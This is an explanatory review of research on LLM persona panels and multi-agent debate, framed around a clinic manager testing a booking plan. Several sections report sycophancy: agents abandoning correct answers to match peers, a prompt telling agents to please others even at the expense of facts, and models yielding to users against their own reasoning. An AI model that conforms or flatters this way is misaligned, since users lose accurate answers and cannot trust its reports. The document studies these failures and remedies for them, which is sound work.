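*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) presents EthosAgents, a method for health dilemmas that creates all the personas in one call and questions each in a separate call. The first prompt requests six contrasting perspectives on a situation, such as someone refusing a vaccine for political reasons. Each persona has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stakeholder role. The model can make the personas differ because it creates them together,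 and the separate calls keep each persona from seeing the others' answers. Each persona writes about 180 words, and the main model combines all six comments into one response.

The system can also choose the persona that best fits a requested value, or average the personas' answers to estimate how opinion is distributed in a population. Combining the comments is closest to what the manager needs. Zhong and colleagues tested this approach on a set of situations with lists of relevant values, rights and duties. A model judged what percentage of these each response covered.

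| Main model | No personas | EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 31.3 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 22.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 23.1 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 26.7 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 30.2 |

The personas helped five models and hurt two. The main model may have dropped some of the values when it condensed the six comments, though Zhong and colleagues don't test this. The result for Qwen 2.5 14B is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 25.5% for what appears to be the same set-up, which would turn a large gain into a loss.

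Zhong and colleagues also tested the contents of the brief. When it contained only a name, a core value and a right or duty, coverage in Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 44.3% to 36.4%. Of the other three items, the ethical framework helped most, while the emotion and the stakeholder role made smaller differences. The role may still matter in a decision like the manager's, because the test scores responses on their coverage of ethical values. That favours personas with an ethical theory and gives no credit for noticing that the receptionist can't answer two phones.

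Zhong and colleagues also describe failures. In a dilemma about refusing to share junk food with a severely obese person, at least three personas stressed health. Others had vague roles, such as "Food Owner" and "Bystander", that gave them little to say about the situation. Asking a model for contrasting perspectives evidently doesn't guarantee them, so someone still has to check the list for duplicates and for personas with no concrete stake before collecting any answers.

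## Do personas keep disagreeing once they talk to each other?

The personas in EthosAgents don't talk to each other. Letting them talk could help, because the receptionist might notice that the patient has misread the clinic manager's plan. But the same agreeable model plays every persona, so they may give way to each other too easily. Suppose the patient says she can't book online, the receptionist replies that a relative could do it for her, and the patient concedes the point. The manager then gets a unanimous report in favour of her plan, which she may find more convincing than one flattering reply.

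Researchers mostly study this question with agents, which are separate instances of a model that exchange messages. The agents often have no persona beyond "helpful assistant". They usually answer exam questions, so researchers can tell when one abandons a correct answer.

### How often a discussion loses the correct answer

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) had two or three agents independently answer multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and MMLU Pro, a harder academic test. The agents then read one another's answers and short explanations and answered again, for five rounds. They ran on Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B or a mixture of the two.

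The main measure is the disagreement collapse rate. It covers only debates in which the agents disagree at the start and at least one of them is right:

collapse rate = (such debates that do not end with everyone agreeing on the right answer) / (all such debates).

Suppose two agents answer 1,000 questions, and on 150 of them one agent starts out right and the other wrong. By the last round, they agree on the right answer in 56 of the 150 and on a wrong answer in 70. In 4 they give two different wrong answers, and in 20 one agent is right and the other is still wrong. The collapse rate is (70 + 4 + 20) / 150, or about 63%. This rate overstates how often agents give in, because it includes the 20 debates in which an agent defended the right answer to the end.

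The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA in percent. The second column gives the accuracy of the team's better model working alone. In the last two columns, another agent acted as judge.

| Team | One model | Debate: accuracy | Debate: collapse | Judge: accuracy | Judge: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama | 85.0 | 83.7 | 86.4 | 85.3 | 41.2 |
| Two Qwen | 85.5 | 83.6 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 41.3 |
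| One Qwen, one Llama | 85.5 | 81.0 | 80.4 | 86.5 | 35.5 |
| Three Llama | 85.0 | 84.5 | 49.4 | 85.4 | 38.9 |
| Three Qwen | 85.5 | 85.6 | 43.4 | 86.1 | 50.0 |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 85.5 | 85.9 | 43.3 | 86.7 | 59.1 |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 85.5 | 84.9 | 51.6 | 86.4 | 50.0 |

Without a judge, every pair of agents did worse than its better model alone. Accuracy fell much less than one might expect from the collapse rates, because the agents agreed on most questions from the start. On MMLU Pro, debates between two copies of the same model collapsed on only about a tenth of all questions.

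Teams of three did better than a single agent, particularly on MMLU Pro, where three Qwen agents scored 72.1% and one scored 66.5%. Some of that gain may come from voting, since two agents can outvote a third that makes a mistake.

To find out why debates collapsed, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score how much each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning for itself. On CommonsenseQA, the score correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned correct answers. This fits the idea that agents give way out of deference, but the two measures overlap, because the researchers told GPT-5 mini to look for agents that changed their answers to match others.

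### Whether a judge helps

The judge read the agents' answers and had to choose one. All seven teams were more accurate with a judge than without one on both tests. However, the judge always ran on Qwen, the better of the two models. When it judged all-Llama teams, the result was slightly less accurate than Qwen working alone, so in that case the manager would do better to ask Qwen directly.

The judge's effect on collapse is also less impressive than it looks. It roughly halved the rate for pairs of agents, but a judge can't leave a disagreement unresolved, which removes one kind of collapse by definition. The judge's rates for pairs on CommonsenseQA were 35% to 41%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin between a right and a wrong answer. With three agents, the collapse rate was higher with a judge in five of eight comparisons across the two tests.

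### Telling agents to be less agreeable

Yao and colleagues also wrote eight system prompts that ranged from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". The troublemaker prompt, at level 1, tells the agent to be accurate and honest and adds "Do not adjust your views simply to please others." The troublemaker is therefore an honest colleague rather than a devil's advocate. The middle levels call for increasing tact and support, and at level 8 the agent's main goal is to please the other agents, even at the expense of the facts.

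The experiments covered every combination of levels, including no special prompt. Two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, and did worst when both were peacemakers. With no special prompt they scored 83.6%, so the best of 45 combinations raised their score by about a quarter of a point. A Qwen agent paired with a Llama agent scored between 79.0% and 82.1%. The widest range was 5.9 points, for the Qwen and Llama pair on MMLU Pro.

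The best combination of roles varied. The mixed pair did best on CommonsenseQA when both agents were troublemakers, while a team of one Llama and two Qwen agents did best with one peacemaker and two troublemakers. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the roles because, they argue, a debate needs some agents willing to accept a good argument. That is plausible, but the highest of dozens of similar scores will also be partly due to luck. On CommonsenseQA, no two-agent combination matched the 85.5% that a single Qwen model scored. How agreeable the judge was hardly mattered.

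### The first speaker has an advantage

In those debates, the agents answered at the same time. In a panel that talks in turn, only the first speaker forms a view without hearing the others. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested how speaking order affects a group made up of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. They used ten pairs of models and four sets of exam questions. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round became the group's answer.

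The researchers measured influence by counting how often the stronger model's answer prevailed on questions where the stronger and weaker models had disagreed when working alone. They excluded the few debates that ended on a third answer. They then tried to help the stronger model when it spoke last by changing how agreeable the agents were.

| | Stronger model's answer prevailed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
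| Stronger model alone | – | 62.3% |
| Speaks first | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Speaks last | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Speaks last, less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Speaks last, less agreeable, with more agreeable weaker agents | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| Speaks last, more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |

Speaking first raised the stronger model's influence by 21 percentage points and accuracy by 2.3 points. When it didn't speak first, making it less agreeable recovered nearly half of that influence and most of that accuracy. Also making the weaker agents more agreeable raised the stronger model's influence further but lowered accuracy, presumably because the weaker agents are sometimes right. When an agreeable expert spoke last, results were worse than with no discussion.

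Stubbornness helped here because the stubborn agent was usually right. When Xu and colleagues made the weaker agents less agreeable instead, accuracy fell by 2.4 points. In the clinic panel, one model plays every persona, so none is stronger than the others. Telling the patient persona to stand firm would give patients' interests more weight, but it isn't a way to make the panel more accurate.

Speaking order matters for moral questions too. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide who was to blame in 1,000 contested dilemmas from a Reddit forum. In one format, two models answered at the same time, then saw each other's reasoning and could revise their verdicts. In the other, they answered in turn.

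When the models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its discussions with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When they took turns, GPT-4.1 conformed the most of the three. If Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 immediately agreed with it in nearly 90% of cases, although the two had agreed in only 66% when neither could see the other's answer. In a statistical model of all the discussions, each earlier verdict in the same round multiplied the odds of giving that verdict by an estimated 8.7 for GPT-4.1, 5.2 for Gemini and 1.05 for Claude.

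A test of whether a persona stands firm can give opposite results depending on when the persona speaks. Speaking order can also change the outcome of the discussion. In three-way discussions that GPT-4.1 opened, over 70% of dilemmas ended with the poster cleared of blame when Claude spoke third, but not when Claude spoke second.

Collecting the personas' first answers separately removes this advantage at the start, but order may still matter afterwards. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which agents read a set of independently written views and were influenced more by those placed later. If the manager shows the patient the other personas' answers, she could shuffle them for each persona, or try two orders and see whether the patient's conclusion changes.

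### One user's mistake can spread through the group

Agents that first answer independently can still become less accurate once they see each other's answers. In *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026), a user stated a wrong answer to an exam question and asked six agents, all small or medium-sized Llama and Qwen models, whether it was correct. Each agent judged the claim independently, then saw the others' one-word verdicts and could change its own over several rounds. Accuracy fell as the discussion went on. Since the agents gave no reasons, they could learn only which of the others agreed with the user.

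As a remedy, the researchers told each agent during the discussion how sycophantic its peers were, using labels from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". They based the labels on how often each model, on a separate set of questions, endorsed a user's wrong answer that it would not have chosen itself. The best version raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points, and that of the smallest Llama model by 22. The same labels improved accuracy by a similar amount on 15 new subjects.

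However, the user was wrong every time, so an agent that rejected every claim would have got a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show whether the labels made the agents better judges of evidence or led them to over-correct.

The agents also saw the user's claim before they gave their first answers, so those answers were independent of one another but not of the user. This is another reason to withhold the manager's opinion.

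### A slanted question slants every answer

Leaving out the manager's opinion doesn't help if the question implies it. "How will patients benefit from booking online?" invites every persona to list benefits, even if none of them sees another's answer. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, argue that agents built on the same model will all answer such a question with the same slant, and that debate will reinforce it.

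They describe a model's answer as a mixture over unobserved "latent concepts", such as what the model takes the question to assume:

P(answer | question) = sum over concepts of P(answer | question, concept) × P(concept | question).

The wording of the question changes the last term. Suppose the model overlooks patients without internet access 90% of the time if it assumes that everyone can book online, and 10% of the time otherwise. If a neutral question gives that assumption a weight of 0.3, a persona overlooks these patients with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. If a leading question raises the weight to 0.8, the probability is 74%. Even if three personas answer separately and their errors are otherwise independent, the leading question raises the chance that all three overlook these patients from about 4% to 41%.

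To test the argument, Kim and Torr rewrote questions so that they leaned one way or the other. For instance, they asked what evidence supports the view that the flavouring MSG is harmful, and also what evidence challenges it. Three small models answered both alone and in debates among four agents. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, when Mistral 7B answered alone, it got all three wordings (the neutral one and both slanted ones) right for 29.9% of questions. With debate, the share fell to 12.1%, and it also fell for the other two models.

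The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Debate lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on neutral TruthfulQA questions from 48.8% to 33.3%, a drop that a slanted question can't explain. On MMLU, it lowered all three models' accuracy by 9 to 15 points whether or not the question was slanted. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, it often helped, raising Mistral's accuracy from 60.3% to 73.3% on one of the slanted versions. Almost all of the TruthfulQA figures for ordinary debate are multiples of 1/99, so these debates probably covered about 99 questions, not the full 817. The results better support the idea that debate is an unreliable remedy for slanted questions than the idea that shared slant makes debate fail.

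The proposed remedy, MoLaCE, steers one model along a direction associated with slanted prompts. It runs the model at seven steering strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and mixes the resulting probabilities with weights that depend on the question. On the TruthfulQA wording that lowered Mistral's accuracy most, MoLaCE raised accuracy from 52.1% to 79.2%. It also raised accuracy on neutral questions, from 64.2% to 74.2%, so it does more than remove the effect of slant.

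MoLaCE needs access to the model's activations, which most users don't have. The manager can instead ask "What would change if all booking moved online?", or ask each persona both a favourable and an unfavourable version of the question. If a persona's two answers differ mainly in which side it takes, the wording is probably responsible.

### Personas can drift or start to echo each other

A persona can also lose its character gradually. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) describe how long conversations between models can lead to persona drift, where a model moves away from the character in its brief, and echoing, where it takes on its partner's language and views. For example, a patient persona that starts talking about reducing the front desk's workload may have adopted the receptionist's concerns in place of its own.

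To measure drift, they ask the persona a set of questions about itself before the conversation and again after turn *t*. Another model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and

drift at turn *t* = 1 − cosine similarity of the two vectors.

A persona whose answers keep the same meaning scores 0. But the score doesn't distinguish a persona that has fallen out of character from one that has changed its mind. If the manager agrees to keep the phone line and the patient withdraws her objection, her new opinion of the plan would count as drift. A fairer test would measure her needs, which should stay the same, separately from her opinion of the plan, which should change when the plan does.

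Luo and Laban trace part of the problem to how programs store conversations. Chat models take a history divided into "user" and "assistant" messages. When two models share one history, an agent's own words may appear under the wrong label, and it may then reply as the wrong character. Luo and Laban instead store each message under its speaker's fixed name, then relabel the history as "self" and "partner" for each agent before it replies. They report that this substantially reduced drift and that human checkers found no echoing. The fix is easy to add to a panel because it doesn't change the models' weights or the content of the messages.

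In a collection of 45,000 conversations, what a persona said depended a good deal on which model it was talking to. When GPT-4o mini played a persona opposite another GPT-4o mini, conversations by the same persona averaged 0.09 apart in meaning, on the scale used for drift. Opposite DeepSeek-V3.2, they averaged 0.34 apart, while the distance between different personas stayed near 0.5. Some of that variation may reflect sensible replies to different partners.

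### Voting without discussion, and shorter discussions

If talking causes these problems, the personas could answer separately instead. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) offer a useful comparison in *Group Perspective Matters* because they gave the agents different personas in every condition. They were studying blind conformity, in which a minority abandons its own reasoning to join the majority. The table shows average results for Qwen3 8B on four sets of mathematics problems and four sets of general and specialist questions. The last column shows how many tokens (roughly, pieces of words) the agents processed.

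| Method | Mathematics | Other questions | Tokens per other question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 65.2% | 68.2% | 3,000 |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3% | 65.5% | 24,300 |
| Debate with selected peers | 72.3% | 73.7% | 7,600 |

Ordinary debate used eight times as many tokens as a vote and was less accurate on the general and specialist questions. It made no difference in mathematics.

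The third method, Wu and colleagues' proposed remedy, measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are after each round. A small trained program then selects which peers' answers each agent sees, and another adjusts the randomness of each agent's next answer. The method also did better than ordinary debate with newer models, raising average accuracy on the non-mathematical questions from 61.7% to 68.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 72.0% to 78.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

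These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show directly that agents conformed less. Removing the program that selects peers reduced accuracy the most, which suggests that limiting what agents see is important. But the programs were trained on questions with known answers, and the manager has no such questions to train a system for her clinic.

Shortening the discussion is a simpler way to limit exposure. Yao and colleagues found that agents became more sycophantic after the first round, and they recommend two or three rounds. But in a pilot by Xu and colleagues, accuracy didn't level off until about the fourth round of debate, so stopping earlier could have lowered accuracy.

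Separate answers also have a drawback, because nobody corrects a mistaken objection. If the data-security specialist misreads the contract and the personas never talk, the error will reach the manager. A reasonable compromise is to collect and save separate answers to a neutrally worded question, then allow one round in which each persona may correct the others' facts. The manager should see both versions of each answer and the reason for any change. None of these experiments tested the whole procedure, but each step addresses a problem found in at least one of them.

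### When there is no right answer to agree on

A debate over an exam question succeeds when everyone reaches the one right answer. The patient and the receptionist, however, can disagree while both being right about what they need. If the receptionist persuades the patient persona to accept the plan, a measure designed for exam questions might count the debate as a success, even though real patients without internet access would still be unable to book. A judge who has to choose between the two would disregard the needs of one of them.

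The collapse rate therefore has no direct equivalent for the clinic, and neither does the finding that stubbornness helps when the stubborn agent is right. Of these experiments, only the one on Reddit dilemmas used questions without a known answer, and there the models acted as outside judges with no stake in the outcome. Sachdeva and van Nuenen showed that models conformed, but could not show that conforming made their verdicts worse. They also found that the models' reasons converged along with their verdicts. In discussions that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap between the values that two models cited grew by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% where they failed to agree.

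Firmer requests for agreement had limited success. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to give consensus more weight, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict five times as often in discussions with Claude and eighteen times as often with Gemini. Yet its discussions with Claude ended in consensus only slightly more often, 93.8% of the time instead of 90.6%. Because the models answered at the same time, they sometimes swapped positions and still disagreed.

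A better test for a panel with conflicting interests would count the objections that disappear without a good reason. Suppose the personas raise eight objections in their separate answers. During the discussion, the manager changes the plan to meet three of them, and another persona shows that a fourth rests on a factual error. If two of the remaining four are missing from the final report, the discussion has lost half the objections it should have kept.

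## How many personas are needed, and how different must they be?

A discussion can only preserve objections that some persona raised, so the clinic manager's choice of personas matters. How many she needs depends on what she wants from them. To learn which interests her plan would harm, she needs about one persona for each interest that conflicts with another. For a factual question, such as whether online booking will reduce phone calls, adding more personas of the same model soon does almost nothing to make the answer more reliable.

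### Six ways personas can differ

| Difference | Example at the clinic | Can a prompt create it? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic label | One patient is 30 and another is 80 | Yes, but the label may change little |
| Stance | One persona supports the plan and another opposes it | Yes |
| Interest | The patient needs a phone line; the receptionist needs fewer calls | Yes, as an assumption about what each person needs |
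| Values | One persona puts equal access first, another the shortest average wait | Yes, though the model may apply them superficially |
| Information | Only the data-security specialist has read the contract | Only if someone supplies the information |
| Underlying model | The patient and the specialist run on models from different companies | No |

A patient and a receptionist played by the same model share its mistakes, because a persona prompt adds no knowledge. If the model wrongly believes that nearly all patients over 80 book appointments online, both personas may repeat the error. Booking records could correct it, and a different model might not have made it.

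Yao's results suggest that a demographic label is the weakest reason to add a persona. A second patient is worth including if he needs something the first doesn't, such as an interpreter. Researchers have seldom studied these kinds of difference separately. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of debate between agents and found that most used the same model for every agent and few tested persona variety on its own.

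### Why extra voices can add little

Suppose that several personas answer the same yes-or-no question and each has a probability p of being right. If their errors are independent, the average of n answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. If their errors are correlated, the variance is larger, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out:

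variance = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r).

Here r is the correlation between two personas' errors. It is 0 if one persona's mistake reveals nothing about whether the other is mistaken, and 1 if they always go wrong on the same questions. Comparing the two variances gives the number of independent opinions that would be as informative as the panel:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is 0.6, five personas count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent opinions. Twenty count as 20 / 12.4, or about 1.6, and no number of personas can exceed 1/r, or about 1.7. If r is 0.2, five personas count as 5 / 1.8, or about 2.8. Making five personas' errors more independent can therefore help much more than adding fifteen personas.

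Measured correlations between personas' errors are often high. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had GPT-5.5 Chat play three roles that judged whether a text supported a claim. A skeptic looked for unsupported details, an advocate looked for reasons to accept the claim, and a domain expert checked names, quantities and coverage. The correlations between pairs of roles were 0.516, 0.645 and 0.858, with the highest between the advocate and the expert. At the average of 0.673, the three roles count as about 1.3 independent opinions. Assigning roles may not have made the model's answers much more independent than asking it again would have. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from one model, at which five answers count as 1.0 to 1.6 independent ones.

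Different models also share many errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models' answers were worth about 1.6 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. The last four models added only 0.22. These experiments used different tasks, so they don't show exactly how much a manager would gain by switching from several personas to several models.

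Correlated errors also make unanimity less reassuring. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time. If five personas of one model all predict fewer phone calls, the manager has little more evidence than if only one had.

### Shared errors and separate interests

The formula applies only when everyone answers the same question and an answer can be wrong, as with "Will online booking reduce phone calls?" It doesn't apply to "How would this plan affect you?" because the correct answer differs from person to person. The patient may lose access to appointments while the receptionist gains time.

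Five personas with highly correlated errors could therefore name five separate needs. Five models with nearly independent errors could also all play young patients with smartphones. They would count as almost five opinions on phone calls under the formula, but cover only one interest. The manager needs a separate count of the interests on her list. She can't use either number to tell whether the simulated needs match those of real patients.

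### How alike the personas' answers are

Personas with different briefs may still produce much the same text. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) measures this by replacing names and numbers in the first sentence of each persona's self-introduction and counting how many of the sentences then match. With Qwen3 4B, 13.6% of the introductions shared one template. The figure was 20.5% with CoSER-Llama 8B, a model built for role-play, but with HER-32B, another role-playing model, 93% of the opening sentences were unique. Shared openings are a warning sign, but two personas can begin alike and then raise different objections.

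Comparing whole answers requires a baseline, because a model's answers vary even when the persona stays the same. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) therefore measures how much more answers from different personas differ in meaning than repeated answers from one persona do. Suppose two answers from the patient are 0.30 apart on average, while an answer from the patient and one from the receptionist are 0.35 apart. Changing the persona then adds only 0.05, and the manager could have got the other 0.30 by asking the patient twice.

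Even this measure doesn't show whether the difference matters. The patient and receptionist could both say that the phone line should stay open, one angrily and the other in administrative language. When making a decision, the manager would do better to list each persona's objections and count those that only one persona raised.

### Two panels that chose the same policy

In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) examined what happens when some members of a panel change. His program, ADEPT, had OpenAI's o3 play six personas in a debate about how hospitals should share 32 ventilators among 58 patients. Each persona's brief gave its principle, typical questions, criteria for deciding and arguments to avoid. The personas made opening statements, replied to one another and then voted secretly on four policies.

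Both panels included the same four personas: a disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse, a virtue ethicist and a consequentialist, who judges policies by their results. The first panel also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. For the second, Zohny replaced those two with a deontologist, who judges policies by duties, and a legal adviser.

| Policy | First panel | Second panel |
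|---|---|---|
| Reassess patients every 48 hours and move ventilators to those with better prospects | Nurse, consequentialist | – |
| Rank patients by prognosis and hold a weighted lottery if there is a tie | Disability advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | Disability advocate, nurse, consequentialist, legal adviser |
| Allocate once and never withdraw a ventilator to give it to someone else | – | Virtue ethicist, deontologist |
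| Give essential workers extra points | – | – |

Both panels chose the second policy by four votes to two, but for different reasons. The majority on the first panel was concerned about discrimination, intentional killing and the trust between families and staff. On the second panel, the legal adviser argued that taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another could be unlawful. The consequentialist added lawsuits, staff trauma and lost public trust to its calculation and changed its vote. According to Zohny's abstract, all four continuing personas changed their final positions, but only three changed their votes. The disability advocate chose the same policy both times.

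The example shows that the same majority can rest on different arguments and supporters. If the manager had seen only the winning policy, she would have missed the legal objection, which could matter more to her than the vote.

The experiment doesn't show that replacing two personas caused the other changes. Zohny ran each panel once, at a setting that makes o3's answers vary between runs, so the same six personas might have voted differently a second time. Running each panel 20 times would show whether votes differed more between panels than between runs of the same panel. The reason for the nurse's switch is also uncertain. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute post *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny attributes it to the legal adviser's warnings, but the nurse's own justification stressed the bond with patients.

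The agreement also doesn't make the policy more likely to be right. Zohny notes that o3 may lean toward options that seem fair or uncontroversial, whatever the personas' briefs contain. He also calls the consequentialist's new calculation "adaptively convenient", because that persona never explained where its figures for lost trust came from. In his post, he warns that some injustices may go unnoticed if nobody on the panel speaks for the people affected. Neither panel included a patient or a patient's relative.

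### Different personas or different models?

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested both kinds of variety with 23 open-weight models, most of them small. Their personas were styles of thinking, such as that of a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each model, they ranked every trio of personas by how differently the model represented the three personas internally, then compared debates among agents given those personas with debates among agents given none.

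Personas lowered accuracy, and similar personas lowered it most. The three most similar personas lowered accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA, while the three most different lowered it by 1.3 and 4.4 points. However, more varied persona descriptions didn't lead to more disagreement in the trios' first answers.

These results are a poor guide to how useful a persona representing a patient would be, because a Zen master has no stake in an exam question and no reason to notice anything others would miss. The loss of accuracy was also smaller in more capable models, and Ferreira and colleagues caution that personas may do better on tasks that reward new ideas.

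Mixing models has worked better than mixing personas, though the gains are uneven. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared five debate methods with asking one model to reason step by step, using four models and nine sets of questions. No method did significantly better than the single model in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and question set. One method, in which a judge decides between an "angel" and a "devil", never did significantly better, and it lowered GPT-4o mini's score on difficult mathematics from 72.9% to 51.9%.

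Zhang and colleagues then generated each agent's reply with either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B, chosen at random. The other four methods improved by 2.7% to 8.2% over the average of their two single-model versions. Compared with the better single-model version, two methods gained more than 2 percentage points, one gained 0.3 and one lost 1.7. Most mixed teams in *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) scored between the worst and best single-model teams. Neither experiment compared varying only the personas with varying only the models under the same method.

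Much of the benefit of using several models seems to come from collecting their answers rather than having them debate. Ferreira and colleagues had 80 teams of three different models debate for three rounds, and compared each debate with a vote over nine separate answers from the same models. The vote was more accurate by about 1 point. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents from five model families also produced slightly less diverse creative work when they debated than when they voted.

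A majority vote can still reject correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but others must have been outvoted. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A manager who asks several models about the law on patient data should therefore check any dissenting answer against the law, even if only one model gives it.

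Mixing different models may also become less useful as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they gave the same wrong answer. Models with the same developer or architecture also shared more errors. It is reasonable to add a second model from another company to the manager's panel, but giving one persona the booking records may do more to correct a factual mistake.

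### Several perspectives inside one reasoning model

Some models already write out arguments between different voices before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied the long chains of reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produced on 8,262 problems. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro identify the different voices in the reasoning, along with each voice's personality and expertise. In one chemistry problem, Gemini found five voices, including a critic that kept checking assumptions.

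DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 21 percentage points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views than that of DeepSeek-V3, a related model without this training. These differences remained after Kim and colleagues controlled for length. The voices in R1's reasoning also varied more in agreeableness and expertise.

Kim and colleagues tested the grader on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of how many people were talking correlated at 0.86 with the real numbers. But a model's reasoning has no true number of speakers to check against, so the voices the grader finds there are its interpretation of the text. Nobody has shown that they are separate processes inside the model.

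Kim and colleagues also strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in a smaller model derived from R1. The model's accuracy on an arithmetic game rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and its reasoning shifted perspective more often. Strengthening other conversational features chosen at random helped much less, so the result doesn't show that internal conversation in general doubles accuracy.

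These findings raise the standard an explicit panel has to meet, because a reasoning model may already consider several perspectives when it reviews the clinic's plan. To show that a panel adds something, researchers would have to compare it with a single reasoning model given the same documents and computing time. Ferreira and colleagues found that long reasoning combined with a vote helped more than anything else they tested. They suggest that going back and forth works better within one model's reasoning than through messages between agents.

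An explicit panel can still have advantages over internal perspectives. The internal voices share one context, so they are all exposed to the manager's opinion if it is there. The model also chooses the voices and settles their disagreements before it answers. In SPINE, models often gave in to the user even though their written reasoning still contained the correct position. With separate personas, the manager can choose whose interests to include, withhold her opinion, and read the objections before they are reconciled.

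### When to stop adding personas

The manager could keep a list of considerations that might change her plan and add any new ones after each persona answers. She could stop once two personas in a row add nothing, as long as each was chosen to represent an interest she hadn't yet covered.

The patient, receptionist, data-security specialist and devil's advocate would each contribute at least one point. A doctor might add that patients will book ten-minute appointments for problems that need thirty, and a patient who speaks little English might add that the booking page needs translating. If a pharmacist and a carer then add nothing, she has six useful personas and a reason to stop adding more. If the last two were instead more patients without smartphones, their adding nothing would not be a reason to stop, because they were likely to repeat what the first patient without a smartphone said.

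None of these studies tests such a rule. Zohny proposes something similar for ADEPT, with automatic measures of whether arguments are new or repeated and a system that suggests missing personas, but he hasn't built either.

The rule's weakness is that it detects when the model stops producing new objections, which may happen well before the manager has heard every important one. If her plan has ten serious risks and the model can identify only seven, adding more personas won't extend the list past seven. Ji's experiment shows how this can happen. He rewrote the three roles' prompts in several ways and tested them on 120 new claims, and the panel got 49 of them wrong with every version. The second round of debate also added little to the arguments in the first, so a manager waiting for new points would have stopped while many answers were still wrong.

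Under this rule, the manager may also never stop if she counts every minor remark, because a model asked for another concern will usually produce one. A point should therefore count only if it could change the plan, and she should judge this herself instead of leaving it to the model that wrote the objections. Before she stops, she can show the list to a model from another developer and ask what is missing. She should also ask one of her own receptionists and a few patients who book by phone. They may know about problems that appear in neither the prompts nor the models' training data.

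## Do simulated stakeholders say what real ones say?

The clinic manager could talk to a few patients who book by phone and compare them with the simulated one. Researchers have made similar comparisons using thousands of people and tens of thousands of written arguments. The simulated people often sounded plausible and sometimes came close to a group's average opinion, but they varied less than real people do and missed many of the reasons real people gave.

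An objection that no real patient would raise can still expose a flaw in the plan, but it isn't evidence of what the manager's patients think.

### Average, spread and arguments

Suppose the manager asks patients without internet access to rate her plan from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Half give it a 1 and half a 3, so the average is 2. A simulated patient that gives it a 2 every time matches the average, but the manager wouldn't learn from it that half the group strongly opposes the plan while the other half barely minds it.

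The simulated patient may also object for the wrong reason. It might say that online booking threatens its privacy, when real patients are afraid of running out of medication before they can get an appointment. The manager could then tighten data security and still lose those patients.

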